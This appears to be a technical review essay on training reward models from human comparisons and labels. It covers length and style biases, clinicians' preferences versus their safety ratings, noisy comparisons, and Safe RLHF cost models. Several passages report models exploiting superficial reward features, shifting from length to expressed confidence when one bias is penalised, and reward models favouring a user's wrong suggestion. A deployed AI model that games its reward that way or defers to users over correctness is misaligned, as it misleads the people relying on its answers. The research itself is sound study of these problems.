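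That model received the state of the scene as numbers. When the researchers trained on camera images instead, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, and from 100% to 5% on a task where the robot pulls the cube. Scores this far below 50% mean the model had learned colour and usually preferred the wrong cube.

### Length and style

In language models, the best-known confound is length. Longer answers are often better, partly because they contain more information, so a reward model can match many human choices by rewarding length alone.

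In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, for this bias. They had each model choose between a wrong and a correct solution to a school mathematics problem. The correct solution was about 170 words long in one version and padded to about 480 in the other. A model that scored only correctness would do equally well on both versions.

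An older model did no better than chance with the short versions but usually chose the padded ones. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, were instead more likely to reject a correct solution when it was long.

Fein and colleagues found other biases that matter more for safety. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When the user suggested a wrong answer to questions that each model had got right without one, the models preferred the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

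The list of style biases is still growing. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures the effects of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test built from public votes on chatbots, using cases where people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer.

Developers often respond by correcting the reward for one bias at a time, which can cause new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward with a penalty for every word fragment in the answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Neither of these side effects occurred without the penalty. They argue that several superficial properties correlate with reward,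 so a model that can no longer increase its reward through length does so through another property.

They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has gone or has moved elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward. None of the 30 published remedies they reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell which had happened. To get that evidence, developers would have to optimise a model against the corrected reward, then check its new answers for correctness and for several biases at once. In the robot tasks, held-out pairs had the same weakness as the fixed sets of answers.

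### What clinicians preferred and what they rated safe

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compares clinicians' choices between answers with their own safety ratings. The data come from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians judge language models' answers to clinical questions. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 choices between two answers, without knowing which of 13 models had written them. They also rated answers from −2 to 2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −1 or −2 marks a clinically meaningful failure.

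For about 5,160 of the choices, the same clinician had rated both answers:

| Rating of the preferred answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer's | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise the last two rows together. The preferred answer was no safer in 46.0% of choices and no more accurate in 39.0%. In 19.8%, it was no better on any of the safety criteria, which also included clinical reasoning and handling of uncertainty.

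Most of that 46.0% consists of ties, though. When the two harmlessness ratings differed, the clinician preferred the safer answer 93% of the time, so the study's title overstates its results. Even 93% may be too high, because a clinician who likes an answer may rate it generously on everything.

The ties still affect training, because something other than harmlessness decided those choices and a reward model trained on them will learn whatever that was. Two equally dangerous answers also tie, so a tie doesn't show that both answers were safe.

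To find out what else influenced the choices, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict them from different groups of features. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that has learned nothing and rises towards 1 as predictions improve.

| Features used to predict the choice | Fit |
|---|---|
| Ratings of harmlessness and accuracy | 0.551 |
| Length, plus ratings of clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
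| Whether the answer refuses or refers the patient onward | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

The study's surface features therefore predict choices slightly better than its safety ratings do. The two groups overlap a great deal. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings improves the fit by 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features improves it by 0.14. Whether completeness is a surface feature is also debatable, because an answer that leaves out a warning sign may be dangerous for that reason.

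The comparison between whole models is weaker evidence. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, the second least preferred, failed in 6.8%. But the models faced different cases, and some had to interpret images such as heart traces, where about 90% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy. A chart in the paper gives a rank correlation of −0.64 between preference and failures, but the printed figures for twelve models give a correlation close to zero.

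The study's biggest limit is that clinicians had to say which answer was better, not which was safer. If two answers were equally harmless, a clinician could sensibly choose the clearer one. The study shows that "Which is better?" is a poor question for teaching harmlessness, but not that clinicians would compare harmlessness badly if asked to.

Elhassan and colleagues propose using the ratings to correct the choices. If the preferred answer has a lower rating for harmlessness or accuracy, they reverse the choice, then refit the Bradley–Terry model. This changes the ranking of the models, but it can't extract anything about safety from the ties.

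### Asking about one named property

The clinicians often based their choices on something other than safety. In the robot tasks, every comparison reflected the true reward, but the reward model learned to predict the answers from the wrong property. Naming the intended property in the question addresses only the first problem.

When no property is named, people may use a different criterion for each pair. Chen and Grauman (2018), in *Compare and Contrast*, showed people pairs of shoes or faces with a list of attributes and asked which difference was most noticeable. Seven people judged each pair, and the most common answer counted as the pair's prominent difference.

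The most prominent difference between two images wasn't always the widest one. Two pairs of faces could both differ in how dark the hair was, yet hair stood out in only one pair. Chen and Grauman predicted the prominent difference from each attribute's average level in the pair as well as the gap, which worked better than always picking the attribute with the widest gap.

Asking every clinician a question such as "Which answer is more likely to harm the patient?" would at least have them all judge the same property. That wouldn't be enough by itself. In the example of the five clips, the teacher always compared closeness, but speed also explained every answer.

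### Pairs that separate the properties

Developers can address the learner's side of the problem by choosing pairs that differ in the intended property but not in the properties that usually accompany it, or the reverse. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, did both for reward models. A language model lists the properties that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in just one of them. The original and the rewritten answer form an ordered pair.

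Such rewriting never changes only the intended property. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, which brings the confound back. The researchers therefore took the same pairs, attached them to an unrelated question, and labelled them "about equal". If neither answer addresses the question, the longer one shouldn't score higher. With this method, developers don't have to guess the confounds in advance. They need only a list of the properties that should count, which is probably much shorter than a list of confounds.

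A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two answers directly improved from 81.2% to 87.8% accuracy on a standard benchmark, and from 77.5% to 87.1% on the benchmark's safety questions. Every version with "about equal" pairs did better than one with only the rewritten pairs. But the "about equal" pairs use irrelevant answers, so it is less certain how well they teach a model to ignore length in relevant answers, which is what developers want.

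These ties probably help because they separate relevance from everything else that differs between the answers. Yu and Grauman's ties, which added almost nothing, were pairs of photographs that people couldn't order. Two clips with the same distance and speed wouldn't have helped the robot's teacher either.

### Stating the reason

A teacher can also explain why they chose one example over the other. Hwang and colleagues attached the reason "the cube is larger" to each comparison of the coloured cubes. In their method, a language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents clips. Training then makes the preference depend on the part of each clip's representation that lies along this direction, and pushes the remaining parts of the two representations towards being equal.

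On the cube-picking task, accuracy after the colour swap rose from 54% to 82% when the pairs came with reasons. It was still 78% when only a quarter of the pairs had one. Part of the improvement comes from training on several tasks together, because the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others. With four tasks, accuracy was 71% without reasons and 77% with them. In the same comparison with camera images, accuracy was 53% without reasons and 96% with them. Software wrote all the reasons, and they were always correct. People's reasons would be less consistent, and people don't always know what drove their choices.

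In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) collected reasons from a real person who compared clips from a car-racing game. The person first said whether each clip was safe, meaning the car stayed off the grass. If only one was safe, it won automatically, and if neither was, the pair counted as a tie. If both were safe, the person chose between them on other grounds, such as distance covered.

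The Bradley–Terry loss then used a target probability of 1 for a win for safety and 0.75 for any other win. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1, so the loss for an ordinary preference is lowest at that gap, while a wider gap always lowers the loss for a safety preference.

After 500 questions, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences. It slowed down for bends and scored lower in the game than a car trained on preferences with ties. The safety questions took an average of 7.9 seconds per pair, slightly longer than the 7.1 to 7.4 seconds for the other questions. The results come mainly from one person's answers, though a second person's answers also kept the car off the grass.

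The person had told the reward model that leaving the road was unsafe, but this reason didn't fully determine what it learned. The car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but much worse when they changed both. The road was grey in every clip, and the researchers think the reward model had come to associate grey with road and green with grass.

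### Do labels have the same problem?

Labels have the same problem. In the table of distances and speeds, a cutoff of 80 cm/s separates the acceptable clips from the ones that came too close, so a classifier can learn "fast" instead of "close". Labels also often rule out fewer confounds than comparisons do. If clip A had moved at 60 cm/s instead of 10, it would have been faster than B, so speed could not have explained the judgement that B is closer, but the cutoff of 80 cm/s would still have fit all five labels.

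Confounds arise even when nobody gives feedback on individual examples. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents trained on the true reward for collecting the coin may learn to run to the right instead.

The racing study directly compared preferences with labels. In one version, the person labelled single moments as good, neutral or unsafe. Given equal amounts of the person's time beyond the first 20 minutes, preferences led to considerably better driving scores, but neither method did much to keep the car off the grass. This isn't a fair test of whether labels can teach safety, because the researchers set the reward for a good moment at 10 and the penalty for an unsafe one at only 1.

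The way developers assemble pairs can introduce new confounds, as Curci and colleagues found when one model wrote all the preferred answers. But a pair can also hold a confound constant, which a label on a single example cannot do. In the MOOVE data, for example, a model's failure rate depends partly on how hard its cases were, but each comparison is between two answers about the same case, so difficulty is the same for both.

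## How reliable are comparisons, and how much damage do wrong ones do?

Wrong answers are a separate problem from confounds, which can mislead a learner even when every answer is right. Advocates of comparisons usually argue that people give fewer wrong answers when comparing items than when rating them.

### Do people compare better than they rate?

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested this by having the same experts rate and compare the same images. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings in three genres, with five experts and 50 paintings per genre. Each expert first rated all 50 paintings in one genre from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, each expert compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs on the same criteria, with ties allowed.

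The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons than when they came from ratings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons and received only one rating per criterion, so mistakes had more chances to average out in the comparisons. To compare single judgements, Zhao and colleagues worked out which painting in each pair the ratings favoured. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared directly, and on 29% when the answer came from their ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. Comparisons still had a modest advantage, but the experts had already studied every painting by the time they started comparing.

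The ratings were less reliable because experts used the scale differently. Individual experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%, although everyone could consult reference paintings for each level. The ratings still helped in converting the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. When Zhao and colleagues anchored the scores to the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on most, two conversion methods differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without anchors.

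The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time and the ratings about 7. Control analyses equalised the number of judgements and experts, but not the hours. A researcher who spent 108 hours on ratings could have used about fifteen times as many raters, which might have produced an equally good ranking.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found that people's comparisons can put items in a more accurate order than their ratings do. In theory this should never happen, since anyone who has ratings can sort them. The researchers gave each of seven tasks to 100 online workers. Each worker either estimated a number for every item or picked the item with the higher number from each pair.

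| Task | Wrong order when comparing | Wrong order from the numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
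| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors in every task. (Search results and taglines have no correct answer, so those rows show how often workers disagreed.) People evidently don't compare two items by estimating a number for each and subtracting.

A comparison also contains less information than a number, so fewer errors per answer don't guarantee a better final estimate. Shah and colleagues pooled the answers of five workers at a time and estimated the true values. For distances between cities, the squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with numbers. For spelling mistakes, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.36 with comparisons and 0.35 with numbers. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks that the researchers analysed this way.

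In Shah and colleagues' theory, the error of both methods shrinks in proportion to the number of answers, so the better method depends on how noisy the answers are, not how many there are. The theory doesn't determine how much less noisy comparisons must be for them to work better, because its upper and lower limits on their error differ by a factor of more than 400,000. The researchers recommend a small trial of both methods on items with known answers, which is probably the best advice available.

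Other results mostly favour comparisons, though not always for accuracy. In *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* (Khan, Xi and colleagues, 2025), people judging how much work software tasks would take spent 15% less time per judgement when comparing than when rating. They also felt more confident, but agreed with each other about as much either way. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) found only one published study that argues for ratings. They point out that ratings are quick and plentiful, but that the best items often all get top marks. In their simulations, when the order of the best items mattered most, rating everything and comparing only the top items worked better than either method alone.

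### Ranking from yes-or-no answers

Coarse ratings can be a poor way to rank items even when nobody makes a mistake. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) considers users who agree on the order of the items but have different standards. Each user approves an item if its score exceeds that user's private cutoff, so the ratings can distinguish two items only if some user's cutoff falls between their scores.

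If the scores of 100 items and the users' cutoffs are both spread evenly at random, 100 users who each judge every item leave about 97 of the 4,950 pairs unordered. A thousand users leave about ten, and 10,000 leave about one. A nearly perfect ranking of n items needs a number of users proportional to n², while sorting by comparisons needs about n log n questions.

The model makes comparisons look better than they are, because it assumes that any user can order any two items, however close. Yu and Grauman found that people often can't. But the model explains why many thumbs-up votes can contain so little information about which of two good items is better.

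### How many questions?

For 100 items, the minimum numbers of answers are very different:

| Aim | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Label every item | 100 labels |
| Find the complete order by sorting | about 660 comparisons (100 × log₂ 100) |
| Compare every pair | 4,950 comparisons |
| Find a cutoff once the order is known | about 7 labels |

The last row uses binary search, in which each label on a middle item settles half of the remaining list. If a sensor already measures the property, as with distance, sorting needs no comparisons from the teacher and seven labels are enough. If the order has to come from the teacher, sorting takes 660 comparisons and saves 93 labels, which makes sense only if the teacher also wants the order or if comparisons take much less effort than labels.

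Comparisons can save far more questions when the cutoff depends on several inputs. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that chooses its own questions and is told that a straight line separates acceptable from unacceptable examples. It can ask for an example's label or ask which of two examples is further from the line.

Suppose the inputs are a robot arm's distance and speed, and the teacher accepts one pass at 50 cm and 40 cm/s and another at 80 cm and 60 cm/s. These labels don't settle whether a third pass at 110 cm and 80 cm/s is acceptable, since it is further away but also faster. If the teacher adds that the second pass is safer than the first, and the boundary is straight, then the third pass is acceptable too. Moving 30 cm further away and 20 cm/s faster made the second pass safer, so making the same change again can't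 make the third less safe.

When each example has two inputs, a learner that uses both labels and comparisons can label n examples after a number of questions proportional to log n. With labels alone, it may have to ask about all n. With three or more inputs, adding comparisons can fail to reduce the number of questions. Kane and colleagues constructed sets of points that require about n questions even with both labels and comparisons. They show that comparisons do reduce the number if no example lies very close to the boundary relative to the others, or if each input can be written in a few digits. Their results assume that every answer is correct.

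Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, allow for mistakes. Their learner uses comparisons to sort a batch of examples, then cuts the sorted list into groups. It finds the cutoff by binary search, taking a majority vote over several labels in each group it checks. The number of labels no longer depends on how complicated the classifier is, because the labels are needed only to find the cutoff in a sorted list.

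However, the guarantee holds only if few comparisons are wrong. The allowed share is proportional to the square of the final error rate, so reducing that rate from 10% to 1% means allowing only a hundredth as many wrong comparisons. Only comparisons between examples on opposite sides of the cutoff count towards this limit. The limit also covers the worst case, in which the mistakes fall wherever they do the most harm.

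### Slips on near-ties

Real mistakes are usually less harmful than random ones, because people tend to make them when two examples are almost the same. If someone says that a pass at 42 cm is closer than one at 40 cm, the error hardly matters, though most measures of ranking accuracy count it the same as any other misordered pair.

Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, propose a measure that accepts a ranking if it misorders only items whose true scores differ by less than a chosen amount ε. They show that the number of noisy rankings a learner needs grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving ε requires about four times as many. Ordering near-ties correctly therefore takes many more rankings, usually for little benefit.

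These slips can even be useful, because their frequency reveals how far apart two items are if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

### Random flips

A judge who presses the wrong button or answers without looking makes mistakes on easy pairs as well as close ones. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* simulated this by reversing 10% of answers at random. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) instead added noise to the underlying rewards before comparing them, which mostly reverses the answers for pairs with similar rewards. The two simulations can do different amounts of damage even when their overall error rates are the same.

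Suppose 95% of judges would say that one clip is closer than another, and 10% of all answers are then reversed. The share that says so becomes 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from log(95/5) = 2.94 to log(86/14) = 1.82. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| True difference in score | Agreement without flips | Agreement with 10% flips | Learned difference |
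|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.42 |
| 2.94 | 95% | 86% | 1.82 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 89.5% | 2.14 |

Comparisons still give the right order as long as fewer than half the answers are flipped, because the majority answer stays the same. But the learned differences shrink, and the largest shrink most. If 10% of answers are flipped, agreement can't exceed 90%, so the learned difference can't exceed log 9, or about 2.20, however large the true difference is. A near-collision and a merely uncomfortable pass may then be scored as almost equally far from a safe one.

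Flips also make it harder to establish the order. They multiply a majority's lead over 50% by 1 − 2ε, where ε is now the flip rate. For close pairs, a learner needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many answers to be equally sure which item the majority favors. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

If the flip rate is known, a developer can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for preference tuning:

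corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the answer as given − ε × loss with the answer reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

At a 10% flip rate, the corrected loss is 1.125 times the ordinary loss minus 0.125 times the loss with the answer reversed. On average, this cancels the effect of the flips. At 40%, the weights are 3 and −2, so the result is a small difference between two large, noisy quantities. At 50%, the answers contain no information, and the formula divides by zero.

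### Label noise in reward models

Reward models show the same pattern as the arithmetic. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested reward models trained on a public set of human preferences with between 0% and 50% of the answers swapped. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and one model stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% swapped. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank steadily, which a developer who monitors only accuracy would probably miss. The model trained on pure noise ordered answers by length rather than scoring them randomly.

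*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that 25% random noise lowered average accuracy on a standard benchmark from 84.3% to 80.4%. Accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions stayed between 74% and 90% at every noise level except when the labels were completely random. The safety questions may contain clearer differences, so this result is weak evidence about borderline cases.

These tests spread errors evenly, but real annotators make more errors on some comparisons than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that disagreement is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts, and that reward models tend to memorise the errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses features such as length to estimate the probability that each pair's preference was flipped. In its tests, the accuracy of ordinary preference tuning dropped quickly as flips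 became more common.

A correction designed for random flips can backfire when the flips follow a consistent pattern, which works like a confound. In one experiment in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), researchers reversed preferences between answers according to length, to create a bias towards shorter answers. When they reversed 20% or more of the preferences, a method built to resist noise did worse than plain DPO.

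### Wrong rankings of video games

Brown and colleagues tested how wrong comparisons affect the behaviour of an agent trained with T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. They added errors to the ranking for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found that T-REX tolerated up to about 15% wrong pairs. The ranking had only nine demonstrations, so 15% is about five of its 36 pairs. They created the errors by repeatedly swapping neighbours in the ranking, which mostly confuses demonstrations of similar quality. Random flips at the same rate might have done more harm.

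In a tougher test with real people, online workers watched pairs of videos from the eight Atari games and chose the better performance or "not sure". Each pair received six answers. The majority answer was used, and pairs without a clear majority were dropped.

| Game | Pairs the crowd ordered correctly | Agent's score, correct ranking | Agent's score, crowd's ranking | Beat the best demonstration with the crowd's ranking? |
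|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% | 221 | 253 | yes |
| Space Invaders | 85% | 1,033 | 1,005 | yes |
| Seaquest | 80% | 747 | 655 | yes |
| Pong | 80% | −2 | −13 | no |
| Hero | 78% | 0 | 2.5 | no |
| Q*bert | 76% | 32,346 | 66,082 | yes |
| Beam Rider | 63% | 3,336 | 3,457 | yes |
| Enduro | 59% | 587 | 0.03 | no |

Brown and colleagues describe the crowd's accuracy as 63% to 88%, but it was 58.6% for Enduro in their detailed results. The agents beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The agent had also failed at Hero with a perfect ranking, so wrong answers can explain at most two of the three failures.

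Accuracy did not predict the results well. Training succeeded on Beam Rider even though more than a third of the pairs were ranked wrongly, but failed on Pong with four-fifths ranked correctly. Which pairs are wrong probably matters more than how many. Each score is also the best of only three training runs. The rewards for Q*bert and Pong extrapolated poorly even with correct rankings, so luck may explain those two results as much as the crowd's rankings do.

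### Cycles and outliers

Some wrong answers can be detected because they form a cycle with others, such as B over A, C over B and A over C. In Zhao and colleagues' study, individual experts produced cycles in only 0.1% to 4.5% of triples, whereas random answers without ties would produce them in 25%. The experts were less consistent when a pair was repeated, giving the same answer between 78% and 93% of the time.

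Taking a majority vote on each pair can produce a cycle even when every judge is consistent, a problem known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose one judge ranks three pictures A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by the same margin, and so does C against A.

Fu, Hospedales and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels*, object to majority voting for this reason, and because it needs several votes on every pair. Their method looks for errors in all the comparisons at once. For each judgement that i has more than j, it fits

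1 = score of i − score of j + γᵢⱼ + noise

Each comparison has a term γ that accounts for whatever the scores can't explain. The method penalises these terms, so most become zero, and it treats comparisons that still have a large γ as outliers.

The five robot clips show why this works. Fitting the scores to the ten correct comparisons by least squares puts neighbouring clips 0.4 apart, and every correct comparison misses the target of 1 by 0.6 or less. An extra answer that wrongly calls A closer than E would miss by 2.6, which is easy to spot, while one that wrongly calls C closer than D would miss by only 1.4. The method is therefore best at catching the errors that would distort the ranking most, and it can work with a single vote per pair.

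An outlier can be a sincere disagreement rather than a mistake. Fu and colleagues give the example of annotators who mostly grew up with *Sesame Street* and find a picture of Cookie Monster more interesting than one of the Monkey King. Someone raised on *Journey to the West* may disagree, and the method would discard that answer to recover the consensus.

### When people really disagree

Lasting disagreement between people doesn't average out as random errors do. Fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's answers treats that disagreement as noise around a shared ranking. Gölz and colleagues showed that the result can favour an option with a lower average value.

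Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many times each person would have to judge the same pair. If each person answers only once, a 60–40 split could come from a mildly divided population or from two camps with strong, opposite views. If each person answers several times, the learner can estimate the strength of that person's preference and average the strengths across people.

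The obvious estimate from d repeats is log[W / (d − W)], where W is the number of wins. It becomes infinite when one option wins every time. The estimate equals log W − log(d − W), and Aiyer and Shao replace each logarithm with the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, up to 1/W for the wins and 1/(d − W) for the losses. Ten wins out of ten then give 2.93, and nine out of ten give 1.83. The average error of this new estimate shrinks exponentially as repeats increase.

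The number of repeats needed per person is proportional to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average value that the ranking has to detect. Halving Δ adds a fixed number of repeats per person and requires about four times as many people. Aiyer and Shao proved that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. However, one of their methods varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average.

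Current data collection falls well short of this. One cited example is a public voting site for chatbots that had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, spread over different questions. The theory also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but a person who remembers their previous answer will probably repeat it, which would make a weak preference look strong.

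### Wrong labels near a boundary

People mislabel examples mainly near the cutoff. Almost everyone would call a pass at 100 cm acceptable and one at 5 cm too close, but people disagree about passes around 30 cm. Suppose the teacher of the five clips mistakenly labels C, at 40 cm, as too close. The labels still fit a single cutoff, so the learner can't detect the mistake from them and places the cutoff between 40 and 60 cm instead of between 20 and 40. If the teacher had labelled E acceptable instead, that label would have contradicted the one on D, and the learner could have noticed.

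Mistaken comparisons are likewise hard to detect when the two items are neighbours. Calling C closer than D swaps them but leaves the order consistent, while calling A closer than E creates cycles that expose the mistake. The undetectable mistakes in comparisons are scattered along the whole scale and each disturbs the order a little, whereas those in labels gather at the cutoff, which is the one thing labels are meant to teach.

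Sorting by comparisons doesn't make an unclear cutoff any clearer. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the number of labels needed depends on how quickly labels become reliable as examples get further from the cutoff. If labels are fairly reliable right up to the cutoff, the number barely grows as the target error falls. In a harder case, where reliability improves only gradually, cutting the error from 10% to 1% takes roughly a hundred times as many labels. Their lower bounds show that hardly any of these labels can be avoided, even with comparisons.

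## Can comparisons define a safety limit?

Comparisons rank examples but don't set a safety limit, so developers who want one have to add an anchor, usually safe-or-unsafe labels. How much they have to add depends on how they plan to use the score.

### Choosing, limiting and adding

| Use of the score | What it has to get right | Judgements that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the safer of two options | The order | Comparisons |
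| Staying under a limit | Which side of the limit each example is on | Labels, or comparisons plus an anchor |
| Averaging harm over many cases | The distances between scores | Judgements about risks or amounts |
| Adding up harm over a long task | The distances, and a zero that means "no harm" | The same, plus an example of no harm |

The example of the robot that mixed distant passes with near-collisions showed why averages need meaningful distances between scores. Totals also need a fixed zero point if the number of scores being added can vary. Suppose one route takes a robot arm past a person once, with a harm score of 3, and another takes it past twice, with a score of 1 each time. The second route has the lower total, 2 rather than 3. If we add 5 to every score, no comparison between single passes changes, but the first route's total becomes 8 and the second's becomes 12, so the first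 route now looks safer.

Adding up harm scores also requires a different zero from the one that marks a limit. If zero means "just acceptable", every acceptable pass has a negative score, so a robot could lower its total harm by making more of them. A developer who wants both a limit and a total needs two fixed points on the scale.

### An imaginary borderline response

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, combined comparisons with labels to set a limit for a language model. Crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, self-harm and invasion of privacy. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher than a refusal for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

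The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the labels together train a *cost model*, C, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. For a pair in which y₁ is more harmful than y₂, its loss is

loss = −log σ( C(y₁) − C(y₂) ) − log σ( s₁C(y₁) ) − log σ( s₂C(y₂) )

where σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe.

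The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Dai and colleagues explain the other two by imagining a response with a cost of zero, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Labeling a response unsafe means judging it more harmful than this borderline response, and the Bradley–Terry model gives that judgement a probability of σ(C − 0). Each label therefore becomes another comparison, made against a borderline response that nobody has to write.

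This fixes the zero point of the cost scale. Suppose an unsafe response has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −1, giving a loss of 0.49. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the comparison term unchanged, but the total loss rises to 4.07 because the safe response now has a cost of 4. The borderline response also has a cost of zero for every prompt, which removes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt.

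Over three rounds of training, the cost models correctly ordered 74% to 76% of test pairs and correctly classified 85% to 96% of responses. The safety limit is only as accurate as these classifications, about one in seven of which were wrong in the later rounds.

### Training under the limit

Ideally, the language model would be as helpful as possible while every response cost zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Training maximises

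reward − λ × cost

and adjusts the weight λ as it goes. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls. Suppose a risky answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. With λ at 0.25, the risky answer wins by 2.5 to 1.5. With λ at 1, the refusal wins by 3 to 1.

They applied this to Alpaca-7B, a small research model from early 2023. From the second round on, they also trained on prompts they had written to provoke harmful answers. On the team's own test prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. People also found the final model more helpful. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the original model left so much room for improvement.

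Two of their comparisons have held up better over time. They tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced the two aims as well as their adjustable λ. They also asked crowdworkers for a single overall preference instead of separate rankings for helpfulness and safety. Agreement between workers fell to 61.7%, from 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, and the resulting model improved much less on harmlessness. This fits the MOOVE study, where clinicians often chose the better answer for reasons other than safety.

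Switching from a limit on every response to a limit on the average matters because an average depends on distances. In the second and third rounds, the average cost had to stay below −3. Ten responses with a cost of −3 each meet that limit exactly, and so do nine with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6. If we read σ(C) as the chance that a person would call a response harmful, we should expect 4.7% of the first set to be harmful and 11.6% of the second. Very safe responses can offset a very harmful one in the average, by an amount that depends on how far below zero the cost model places them.

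### Can comparisons swamp the labels?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that this kind of cost model has a structural flaw. A prompt with K responses has K labels but K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so comparisons increasingly outnumber labels as K grows. If a safe response is judged more harmful than many other safe responses, those comparisons could push its cost above zero even though it is labelled "safe".

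A small case shows when this can happen. Suppose a prompt has four safe responses, S1 to S4, in order of increasing harm, and one unsafe response, U. All five start with a cost of zero. At that point, each comparison that a response wins as "more harmful" pushes its cost up by 0.5 and each one it loses pushes it down by 0.5. A "safe" label pushes it down by 0.5 and an "unsafe" label pushes it up by 0.5. The first training step then depends on how often each label counts:

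| Response | Effect of the comparisons | Total if each label counts once | Total if labels count in every comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | −2 | −2.5 | −4 |
| S2 | −1 | −1.5 | −3 |
| S3 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
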